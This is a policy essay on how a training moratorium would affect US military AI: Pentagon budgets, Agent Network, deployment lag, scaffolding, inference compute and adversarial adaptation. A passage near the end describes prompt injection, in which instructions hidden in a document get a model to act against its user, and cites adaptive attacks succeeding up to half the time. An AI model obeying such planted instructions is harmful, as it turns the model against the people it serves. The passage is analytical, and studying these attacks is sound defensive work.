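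The request doesn't divide the $46 billion between the tiers, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much is for training. The largest piece, $29.5 billion, would pay for secure data centres at several sites and the first chips and supercomputers for them, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). Chips that train models can usually also run them, so a moratorium would waste less of this money than the plans for Tier 1 might suggest.

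Some reasons for building the centres are unrelated to training. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had struck at commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which is an argument for hardened, government-owned centres whatever work they run. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported that officials also want to stop buying chips in small, scattered batches.

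The Pentagon also probably could not match the leading companies with this money. In the same testimony, Stanley argued that it should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it, and put private spending on AI infrastructure at over $400 billion in 2025. The Pentagon's $46 billion, spread over several years, is about a ninth of that. Tier 1 looks better suited to training specialised models on secret data than to replacing the frontier models that companies would have stopped making.

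A moratorium would not threaten less conspicuous spending on networks and data. The trade publication MeriTalk put the total request for AI and joint command systems at $58.5 billion. That leaves $12.5 billion beyond the sovereign infrastructure, for systems such as Maven and for connecting the services' networks. Courtney pointed out that the services label their data differently, so one service can't easily retrain another's model or even test it independently. The Pentagon could fix this during a moratorium, which would make frozen models more useful.

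Much of the money may never arrive. All $102.5 billion in the table is "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have to approve separately from the regular defence bill. In its version of that bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's $350 billion mandatory request into ordinary spending, including $9.4 billion for missile defence (*Defense, 2027*). The committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve lasting progress.

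### What Agent Network would lose

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, two weeks before its first demonstration was due. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The department says commanders make every decision and the agents don't select or strike targets on their own. The CDAO leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and the named contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company. MeriTalk listed operational planning and "predictive targeting" among the intended uses.

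Suppose an agent in the Pacific comes across a satellite image of an unusually empty harbour, an intercepted message about fuel and a report that a naval exercise has ended early. To turn these into options for a commander, the model has to

- read different kinds of material in more than one language;
- search the right databases for anything related;
- keep track of what it has found, perhaps over many hours;
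- tell strong evidence from weak, and admit when it doesn't know;
- do all this fast enough on the chips available in a classified data centre.

Existing models can do each of these to some extent, but doing them reliably in sequence is harder. If an option depends on 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all 20 right only about 67% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A newer model that was right 99.5% of the time would raise this to about 90%. But engineers could get the same improvement from the old model by adding a check that caught and corrected three out of four errors, a form of scaffolding that a moratorium allows. The check would work less well if it relied on the same model, which might overlook its own mistakes.

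Only the first demonstration has a published date. The other milestones in this table follow from promises made by Hegseth and Stanley and in the launch announcement.

| Milestone | What it needs | Under a training moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration, due by 9 July 2026 | A model that already existed | Intact |
| Connecting agents to intelligence and operational systems | Access to data, documented interfaces | Intact |
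| Operational testing and authority to operate | Testers, test data, a model that stays the same | Intact, and probably easier |
| Adapting agents to a region's equipment and dialects | Fine-tuning | Intact under a compute limit, void if all training stops |
| Replacing the model within 30 days of each release | New releases | Void after the last one |
| Dependable predictive targeting and campaign planning | Possibly a more capable model | Delayed unless better scaffolding is enough |

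Users would still get an upgrade months after a moratorium began. Suppose it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a company releases its last finished model on 1 March. The 30-day rule would put that model into Agent Network by 31 March. If approval took the three to six months that Courtney described, the model would arrive between June and September. Users would notice the moratorium only when the upgrade after that was due.

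Some critics doubt that agents can do this work at all. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that language models perform a limited amount of computation for each token, so they will make things up when a task needs more than that allows. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cited this as a reason for caution about Agent Network. The argument is weaker for an agent than for a model working alone, because an agent can hand a hard calculation to an ordinary program. But if Sikka is right about some tasks, a newer model of the same design would have the same kind of limit, so Agent Network would lose less by not getting it.

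A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how each AI agent performs is already a major challenge because so many offices are building them. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, but the Pentagon would still have to decide who is responsible for the ones it made.

### The latest model or a good enough one

Neither the strategy nor Memorandum 11 specifies what a model must be able to do. Hegseth asked for the "latest and greatest" and Trump for the "most advanced", descriptions that will always fit some model. The only benchmark the strategy makes a condition of procurement is for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth meant the absence of ideological tuning. The CDAO must also measure how much people use AI systems and how they affect missions, but the strategy sets no minimum for either. More precise requirements may exist in secret, since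 the strategy has a classified annex and Trump ordered one for the memorandum.

A supporter of a moratorium could reasonably conclude that American procurement requires only parity with the market, not future models. If no developer releases anything newer, an agency that has installed the newest model can comply with the 30-day rule indefinitely. The gap between the public and national security staff would also close once the slowest classified network caught up, so a general freeze would achieve one of Trump's aims without procurement reform.

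This is a fair reading of the orders, because the instruction depends only on the number of days since release. Hegseth's preceding complaint about models that are "months or years old" fits this reading badly, since every frozen model would eventually be years old.

This reading does not fit the reasons for the orders. Trump wanted "technological overmatch" and an "enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, so the Pentagon's models have to be compared with those of foreign armed forces, not with those the American public uses. If only the United States stopped training, the Pentagon could comply fully with its own 30-day rule while a rival's models overtook its own. If the rival stopped too, the Pentagon would keep its lead in models for as long as the limits prevented the rival from catching up.

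## How far behind the frontier are deployed military models?

Hegseth's rule sets a 30-day target for getting new models to military users, and the Pentagon has both beaten and missed it by wide margins. One official says the department integrated a new version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release. ChatGPT took almost seven months to reach the Pentagon's unclassified platform, and the version that arrived was already out of date.

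An agency whose deployed models lag the frontier still has better models to adopt when a moratorium stops training. The further behind it is, the longer it keeps getting upgrades.

A new model reaches an analyst in four stages. A developer trains and releases it, security officials approve it, engineers install it on a network of the right classification, and the analyst's office works out how to use it. Deployment lag is the time from a model's public release until it is usable on an agency's network, which covers approval and installation. It excludes the time a company keeps a model to itself before release and the time an office needs to change its habits after installation.

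### Before public release

The most capable models are often unreleased, and outsiders can rarely tell how far ahead of released models they are. Agencies sometimes get access before release, as the NSA did with Mythos.

Some officials may soon see every leading American model before its release. In August the administration told the largest developers that the government would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. But testing a model doesn't make it available on analysts' networks, and most agencies will still have to wait for the release.

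### Approval for unclassified work

The Pentagon gives cloud services an "impact level" according to how sensitive their data may be. Level 5, the highest for unclassified material, covers controlled unclassified information. This is sensitive government information that requires specific safeguards (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Personnel records and technical drawings are typical examples. Level 6 is for secret data, and people in the field sometimes call top secret networks "level 7".

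Staff may not put level 5 data into the commercial ChatGPT, so OpenAI and the Pentagon had to build a separate version. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official who had taken part in such work called it "arduous". Engineers have to find the computing power, track users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment that houses the model, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get into that environment or the model could get out.

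OpenAI announced on 9 February that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). On 16 June, an OpenAI official said it would go live in "early July", according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). It went live on 31 August, about eight weeks late. Grok took even longer. The Pentagon signed an agreement for it around the time GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, and it also arrived on 31 August.

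ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, launched with a model named GPT-5.4 Terra. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon". GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had already reached Amazon's cloud services for federal agencies in June. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by 4 August, government users could also get GPT-5.6 through a commercial ChatGPT product with FedRAMP authorization, the general federal security approval for cloud services. GenAI.mil was therefore almost three months behind other parts of the government on GPT-5.4 and at least 27 days behind on GPT-5.6. Because OpenAI supplied the models in both cases, the Pentagon's stricter requirements and its own preparations probably caused most of the delay.

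The Gemini figure looks very different. An anonymous Pentagon official gave it to the New York Times while rejecting the idea that the department was too slow to adapt, and the article didn't identify the version or the network. The figure is still plausible because Gemini had been on GenAI.mil since December, so Google only had to replace the model in an existing environment.

| Case | Start | Finish | Days |
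|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier: ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement, 9 February 2026 | Live, 31 August 2026 | 203 |
| New supplier: Grok on GenAI.mil | Agreement, around 9 December 2025 | Live, 31 August 2026 | About 265 |
| Update: GPT-5.6 on GenAI.mil | Open to other federal users by 4 August 2026 | Still to come on 31 August 2026 | At least 27 |
| Update: a Gemini model | Commercial release | Integration | 4 or fewer |

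The 203 days for ChatGPT measure how long it took to add a supplier, so they are a poor guide to how long an update to the next version of ChatGPT will take. The count also starts from an announcement, when the model that eventually went live may not have been finished. Update times matter more for a moratorium, since a halt would stop new versions from every supplier. Agencies could still add suppliers under a halt, and one that had only Gemini could still gain something by installing another company's last model.

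### Classified networks

The military's main secret network is SIPRNet, and its top secret counterpart is JWICS. Special access programmes, which protect particularly sensitive projects, have further restrictions. These systems are separate from the public internet, so a developer can't simply send them an update. Someone has to move the model across a controlled boundary and install it on chips in a secure building, and the people who maintain it there need security clearances. A company also can't use spare capacity in its commercial data centres to run models on a secret network. Much of this work has to be repeated at the next level of classification.

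Public dates give only a rough idea of how long it takes to get models onto classified networks. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it had an agreement to deploy models on them, according to ExecutiveGov. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for the same purpose, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Almost five months later, on 22 September, Mazol still described deployment as something to come, telling a conference "We're going to proliferate frontier models" to the secret, top secret and special access networks, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

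Maven moved faster and, by Michael's account, had finished replacing Claude months before September. Some of its users may well have had ChatGPT on a classified network before office staff had it on the unclassified one. Palantir could fit a different model into a system that was already approved, and the President had set a deadline for removing Claude. Classification slows installation, but a sufficiently urgent project can finish before a routine one at a lower level.

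These dates don't apply to models in weapons. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and OpenAI considers ChatGPT poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. Drones and ships' missile defences run quite different software, which could be much further behind the frontier or much closer to it.

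### From access to use

A million people had used GenAI.mil within two months of its launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Mazol put the number at 1.7 million in September, out of a workforce of 3 million. About half a million of them, a sixth of the workforce, seemed to be using AI nearly every day.

Officials have not counted users consistently. That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", three times Mazol's later estimate of daily users. Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in.

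The growth may also be less dramatic than it appears. Michael and Mazol both compared the new figures with a baseline of 80,000 users. But the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* puts the number of people who had used NIPRGPT, an earlier military chatbot, at about 700,000. One defence official thought NIPRGPT was more capable than the first tools on GenAI.mil. Not everyone recognised the new platform as official. When a pop-up with the line "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on military computers in December, people in one senior Army official's office wondered if someone had hacked them, DefenseScoop reported.

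Logging in to a chatbot takes much less change than reorganising an office around it. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot with saved instructions), and the Department of War promised "additional features sequenced over time". The official who got four hours' work done in 20 minutes at home had complained that they couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil. Yet DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Pentagon staff had made 100,000 agents on the platform by April, and the CDAO later counted hundreds of thousands.

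Both accounts could be accurate if people mean different things by "agent". The OpenAI source who spoke to Vincent said a custom GPT could, for example, fill in travel forms. The frustrated official wanted software that could work inside an inbox. A count of agents doesn't distinguish a saved set of instructions for a travel form from a program that takes over part of someone's job.

Deeper changes to military command systems can take two years. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Radha Iyengar Plumb and Michael Horowitz (2025) describe a programme to connect data from all the services in operations centres around the world. It took 18 months to reach a minimum working version and another six to deploy globally. They present this as a success, and Plumb, who used to run the CDAO, had reason to present her old office's work favourably, so two years is probably quick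 for a project of that kind.

Some of the lag is deliberate. Stanley told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each task to reduce inference costs. An office that summarises routine reports with a small, older model may be making a sensible choice.

Public audits don't measure how far deployed military models lag behind the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. GAO separately reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies, but it could examine inventories of AI uses from only 11 because the Defense Department doesn't have to submit one. The most useful audit may be a February 2026 joint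 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, integrated Maven, but it is classified. The Pentagon's inspector general listed it when announcing a follow-up on earlier AI recommendations (DoD OIG, 2026).

### What agencies would still receive after a freeze

Suppose the best public models improve steadily until developers release their last new model on 1 January 2027. An agency with a lag of *d* months is then using the model that was best *d* months earlier. If it keeps installing models at its usual speed, it will receive the last one *d* months into the halt, and by then its models will have improved by as much as the frontier did in the *d* months before the halt.

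The agency's loss is how far it falls behind where it would have been had training continued. The loss is zero for the first *d* months of the halt. After that, it is *m* − *d* months of progress, where *m* is the number of months since the halt began.

One hypothetical agency has a lag of three months, about as long as GPT-5.4 took to get from Amazon's federal cloud to GenAI.mil. Another has a lag of 12 months, which is a guess for a classified system with many connections to rebuild.

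| | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the best model in use on 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Arrival of the last model | 1 April 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Loss after two years of a halt | 21 months of progress | 12 months of progress |
| Period without upgrades if releases resume after six months | April to October 2027 | January to July 2028 |

The slow agency seems better off after two years only because it started so far behind. Its lag delays the loss but does not reduce it. If releases resume after six months, both agencies still go six months without an upgrade, but the slow agency's gap comes after the halt has ended, so in the summer of 2027 its planners could easily conclude that the pause had not harmed them.

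If an agency's bottleneck is integration, it has more than *d* months of progress to absorb. If the slow agency's staff need another year after installation to build the last model into their work, they would keep improving until January 2029, or perhaps finish sooner because no new model would interrupt them.

The calculation assumes that an agency has enough chips to use the last model widely once it arrives. OpenAI's Mohammed Husain told Defense One in June that more intelligent models would "consume more tokens", so an agency short of chips might have to ration its best model for years. That agency would take longer than *d* months to catch up, though it would also have more left to gain.

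Faster procurement would make military users notice a halt sooner. If every part of the Pentagon met the 30-day rule, *d* would be one month or less, and users would notice almost immediately. With four-day updates, they would notice as soon as the next expected model failed to appear.

Pentagon leaders don't see their own delays in deploying models as a reason to accept a slowdown. Graham reported that Stanley rejected the idea in September as "unilateral disarmament". If a rival kept training, having a few months of upgrades left to deploy would indeed help little.

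### Slow diffusion and fast cyber operations

*Engines of Power* (2023), by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, gave a general reason to expect long delays. It argued that a general-purpose technology such as electricity affects military power more broadly and slowly than a narrower invention such as the aircraft carrier. Many of the effects are indirect, because the technology makes the civilian economy more productive, and the armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Ding and Dafoe based this mainly on the history of electricity and thought that AI would plausibly follow the same pattern.

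If they are right, a lead of a few months in the best model matters less than how thoroughly an armed force learns to use the models it has. Even after a halt of a year or two, it would still have plenty to learn. Plumb and Horowitz similarly wrote that "the real U.S.-China AI race is about adoption". But they wanted the Pentagon to speed up, and never suggested that it could do without new models.

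The argument may not support a halt by one country alone. If military strength comes from civilian industry, that country might lose engineers and investment to its rivals and have weaker armed forces a decade later. Existing models would continue to spread through its economy in the meantime, which would offset some of the damage.

AI might also spread much faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, whereas a clerk needs only a browser to use a chatbot, and GenAI.mil had its first million users within two months. But Ding and Dafoe focused on the slow reorganisation of work that follows access. GenAI.mil has half a million daily users but few connections to their other software, which suggests the Pentagon is still near the beginning of that reorganisation.

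The diffusion argument applies poorly to cyber operations. A small team of specialists can use a new model against a network as soon as they have it, without retraining a large workforce or waiting for the economy to adapt. They can also quickly check whether a flaw the model finds is real. The NSA's early use of Mythos supports this only in part, because officials still called that use "experimental" in August. The agency got access quickly, but nobody has shown publicly how soon it got operational results.

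Defenders also depend on slower work than attackers do. A model might find a flaw in an afternoon, but engineers then have to fix it on every affected system, including old ones that they can't easily take offline. An attacker needs only one system that the engineers haven't fixed. A defence ministry with a large backlog of known flaws could use a halt in training to work through it, provided that nobody else was training a model to find new ones.

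For the NSA's hackers, the lag *d* is close to zero. Under a two-year halt, they would lose almost 24 months of progress, starting in the first weeks. At that point, a logistics office with a 12-month lag would still be installing models from the year before the halt.

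## Would a frozen model keep its value?

The usefulness of the last model released before a moratorium would still change after an agency installs it, even though its parameters stay fixed. Engineers can make it more useful by building better software around it and letting it compute for longer on each task, but its knowledge goes out of date and opponents learn where it fails. A frozen model would probably keep getting more useful for clerical work for years, but in a weapon that an enemy can study and jam, it could lose much of its value within months.

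### Better software

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) published an early survey of gains without new pretraining, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same score without it. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, though often only on one kind of task. They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate.

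The survey covered tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Prompting and scaffolding did not change the model's parameters. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, improved performance more than a ninefold increase in training compute would, but used about ten times as much inference compute. The other techniques involved some fine-tuning, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost.

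Developers have since trained their models to reason in steps and use tools, so a model frozen in 2027 would already contain many of these gains. More recent tests are a better guide to the gains that remain. *StarHarness* (2026) used an automated search to develop a scaffold with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then ran it unchanged around other models. The tasks resembled office and IT work in large companies.

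| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 with the scaffold | GPT-5.5 with the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0% | 50.8% | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3% | 37.8% | 43.7% | 48.5% |
| AutomationBench | 57.1% | 59.6% | 83.2% | 84.9% |

GPT-5.4 with the scaffold beat the newer GPT-5.5 without it on all three benchmarks. When both models had the scaffold, GPT-5.5 stayed ahead by less than five points. An agency doing this kind of work with only basic scaffolding could therefore make up for at least one missed upgrade by improving that scaffolding.

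*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another. But when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models and three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. It mainly changed the cost, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another. All three scaffolds were good, established coding tools. The Pentagon official who couldn't connect GenAI.mil to an inbox had much more limited software, so that platform can probably still improve a lot.

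New models have still tended to improve performance more than new scaffolding has. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results on a programming benchmark. With the same basic scaffold, the success rate rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, released within a year of each other. Changing the scaffold made a smaller difference for GPT-4o, which scored 23.2% with the worst scaffold and 38.8% with the best.

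A freeze would at least give engineers a stable model to build around. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) tested automatically built scaffolds for agents that defend software. A scaffold built for Google's Gemma-4-31B raised that model's success rate by 32.2 percentage points. A scaffold built for a different model raised Gemma's rate by 24.5 points but lowered a third model's by 12.2. An agency that replaces its model every few months may have to redo this work each time, whereas scaffolding for a frozen model would keep its value.

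Small models, which can run on the few chips aboard a ship or truck, could also benefit. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these, it outscored the full-size GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. On one benchmark, though, the scaffold exploited a shortcut in the questions, and intelligence reports are unlikely to contain such shortcuts.

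### More computing for each task

A frozen model can also work longer on each problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how much this helps by giving models far larger token budgets than usual and letting them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, going from 16,000 tokens to ten million added 0.3 points.

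Cyber operations are among the tasks that benefit most from running a model with more compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to 14 for the strongest models. AISI had earlier estimated that, at the smaller budget, the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so using twenty times the compute gave about the same gain as 13 months of new models.

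An agency can get that gain only once, and a team that already runs its models at 50 million tokens per task has it. Another twentyfold increase would take a billion tokens per task. Newer models also made better use of large token budgets than older ones, so the comparison makes the frozen model look better than it is.

Defenders may benefit less from extra computing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared a set of hacking challenges with an exercise in which agents investigated the records of an intrusion. Extra computing led to more successes in the hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve results in the investigation. A hacking agent can see whether an attempt worked and try again, but an investigator often gets no such feedback. AISI also suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is poor.

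Another way to use compute is to run several copies of a model in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with work in a continuing environment, such as a computer system that the agent changes as it works. Giving ten agents the same network to search might therefore achieve less than giving one agent ten times as long.

More inference can partly replace a larger training run. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with about 111,000. The article puts the ratio at roughly 25 to one, although these figures give about 14 to one. Beyond a certain point, extra tokens stopped helping.

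A small team of NSA hackers could use such large compute budgets, but the Pentagon, already short of secure compute, couldn't offer them to every GenAI.mil user. Inference has been getting much cheaper, partly because developers keep training smaller models that do the same work. A strict moratorium would prevent further savings of that kind.

### Failures that need training

Scaffolding repairs some kinds of mistakes better than others. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two small models planned trips with many constraints. Sometimes a model got stuck in a loop or ran out of steps before delivering a plan, and sometimes it delivered a bad plan.

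An automated process then rewrote the scaffolding over several rounds without changing the models. On tasks held back from this process, the smaller model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 and the larger model's from 0.32 to 0.44. The new scaffolding made loops much rarer but didn't reduce the number of bad plans. Fine-tuning the larger model on 98 of its own successful attempts cut the share of attempts with bad plans from about a quarter to one in twenty. These models had only four and nine billion parameters, so the limit on what scaffolding can achieve may be higher for a frontier model.

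*SIA* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with about 120 billion parameters. Better scaffolding alone raised the model's accuracy on a legal benchmark from 13.5% to 50.0%, and further training raised it to 70.1%. When the task was to speed up a program, scaffolding barely helped, but training cut the running time by 92%. An agency that could change only the scaffolding would have gotten most of the improvement on the legal benchmark and hardly any on the programming task.

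### Old knowledge and new conditions

A model learns nothing about events after its training data ends. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested eight models, all now old, on questions generated from daily news. Their average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% at the start of 2020 to 50.7% at the end of 2024, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was higher on the earlier questions partly because the models' training data covered many of those events.

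When Dai and colleagues gave the models recent news articles found by search, their answers improved, but accuracy still declined over time. Even when the models were given the article that contained the answer, most did worse on newer articles, although accuracy was around 90%. The researchers concluded that the models' general understanding of the world had become outdated, as well as their knowledge of specific facts.

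The evidence for such ageing is mixed. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline in eight frontier models over 26 months on questions another model had written from research papers, but it did find a decline on fill-in-the-blank exercises made from the same papers. Recall of particular wording seems to suffer more than reasoning does.

A model's knowledge can also be weak well before its training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models knew newer medical guidelines less well than older ones, and that their knowledge declined steadily instead of dropping suddenly at the cutoff. A model frozen in January 2027 might therefore already have weak knowledge of 2026.

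Search would solve much of the problem of outdated knowledge for an intelligence analyst. Suppose a foreign brigade gets a new commander in 2028. A frozen model can name the new commander if it looks up the brigade, but it may rely on what it learned about the old one when the analyst asks a broader question, such as how the brigade is likely to react to a blockade. The software around the model can force a search, but only if someone has foreseen the need for one.

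Search helps much less when the kind of data changes. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Russian vehicles advanced under thick fog in late 2025 because most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras. Ukraine responded by fitting many of its drones with thermal cameras. Human pilots had to get used to a different picture, but a vision model trained only on daylight images would probably need further training to recognise vehicles by their heat.

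### Opponents who adapt

An enemy will look for whatever makes a model fail. For example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to defeat KataGo, a Go system stronger than any human, while KataGo itself stayed unchanged. Training them took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of their games against it. They still lost to amateurs, because they had learned KataGo's weaknesses and very little about playing Go well.

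Language models have comparable weaknesses. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document so that a model reading it does something its user never asked for. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) first tested defences against fixed attacks, and several did well. When attackers could watch the results and revise their attempts, they succeeded up to 50% of the time. The second test used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, so the figure overstates the usual risk, but good results against known attacks clearly don't guarantee much protection against new ones.

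The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a weapon can lose its value. Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, worked well at first but became less effective as Russian forces adapted, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Kyiv Post described a Ukrainian assessment of nearly 3,000 shells, in which the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August. Data for the later months were incomplete, and crews skipping steps when programming the shells may have caused some of the misses. The Ukrainian military eventually stopped using the shells.

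JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, also began missing their targets within weeks of their introduction in February 2023. The manufacturer supplied an improved version that May, and Ukraine kept using the kits. A Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal quoted the assessment that Excalibur had lost its potential "in existing versions", so an updated shell might have worked better.

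Estimates of the usual pace vary. Defense One (2024) reported Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, as saying that a Ukrainian radio lasted about three weeks before it needed reprogramming, but Kyiv Post quoted him as saying three months. CEPA cited an estimate of two weeks to three months for drones and the defences against them.

Results can change for reasons other than adaptation. Ukraine intercepted 67 of the 179 ballistic missiles that Russia fired from June to September 2025, but only 14 of 78 in most of October, after reports that Russia had modified its Iskander missile. *Iskander*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, reaches no firm conclusion about the cause. Ukraine had intercepted an even smaller share in the first months of the year, so the summer's higher rate may have been the exception.

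An opponent that can see the results of its attempts will eventually find a way to defeat a system that never changes, whether that system is an Excalibur shell or a frozen language model. A model on public sale may even be easier to study than a shell, because a rival can practise on it for years before a war, and a trick that works on one copy will usually work on the others.

The comparison fails in other respects. Russia could jam a satellite signal across a whole front, but a model on a closed network does not depend on one, and foreign spies seldom see its answers. Most office work involves no opponent. Engineers can also change a model's instructions, filters and tools within days without retraining it, so even a fully frozen model would be closer to the updated JDAM than to Excalibur.

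A moratorium would also limit opponents, since the programs that beat the Go AI KataGo were trained. But a compute limit designed for frontier models would hardly affect such small training runs, and human experts learned to use the same strategy.

### How much post-training to allow

A ban on large pretraining runs would affect most agencies only through their suppliers, and months late because of deployment lag. Either that ban or a ban on all post-training would deny them the next model, but the post-training ban would also immediately stop them from repairing or adapting the one they had.

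If a model obeyed instructions hidden in enemy documents, its developer could respond only with filters and other outside checks. Retraining would give the developer another option, though it might not fix the problem, since the prompt-injection paper found that training against attacks fails when the examples miss some of the attackers' strategies. Agencies also could not adapt a vision model to thermal cameras or a translation model to a new dialect.

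These jobs are usually small enough to need no approval under MIRI's draft treaty, as with the agency that had a million classified reports. But the allowance can't be set as a small percentage of the original training compute, because 1% of a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times the draft's ceiling for post-training and equal to its limit for a new model. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching a model to use a web browser took 0.01% of its training compute, which for this model would be 10²² FLOP, exactly where the approval requirement starts.

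A generous allowance could let capability keep growing. Ruiloba Portilla examines a process that the philosopher Toby Ord described. A developer lets a model use a lot of inference on hard problems, keeps the best answers and trains the model to produce them with less inference. The improved model can then tackle harder problems, and the developer repeats the process. Ruiloba Portilla's data can't show whether companies do this continuously, but the cost of a given level of performance was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the answers cheaper to produce.

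If each round is equivalent to a 50% increase in training compute and a developer completes four rounds a year, the gain after two years is equivalent to using about 26 times the training compute (1.5⁸), even if every run stays below the limit. The gains might well shrink from round to round. But the method works best where software can check the answers, as in programming and hacking, so the abilities that worry supporters of a moratorium could grow fastest.

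Agencies therefore need some post-training, but the moratorium must limit the total amount allowed. Military users would have good reason to accept a limit that still let them adapt models to new dialects and vehicles. A limit high enough to rebuild a model's general abilities every few months would give them something close to the next generation, which would defeat the purpose of the moratorium.

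### Six missions after two years

Nobody has measured how a military model performs over a two-year freeze, so the ratings in the table are the author's estimates. They are for a freeze in which rivals have also stopped training, because a rival's newer model would add to the losses, especially in cyber operations. A "small" change is one that users would barely notice, a "moderate" change would require them to adjust their work, and a "large" change could decide whether they used the model for the task at all.

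The rating for translation is the least certain because none of the tests above measured it. For autonomous weapons, much depends on how quickly updates reach the field. CEPA put the American development cycle at three or four years, so permission to fine-tune a drone's model would help little if the new version arrived long after the enemy had changed tactics.

| Mission | Gain (author's estimate) | Loss if small fine-tuning runs are legal (author's estimate) | Loss if all post-training is illegal (author's estimate) | Main reasons |
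|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Large | Small | Small | Basic software holds users back today; search can supply current rules; no opponent |
| Translation | Small | Small | Moderate | Slang and code words change, and glossaries cover only some of them |
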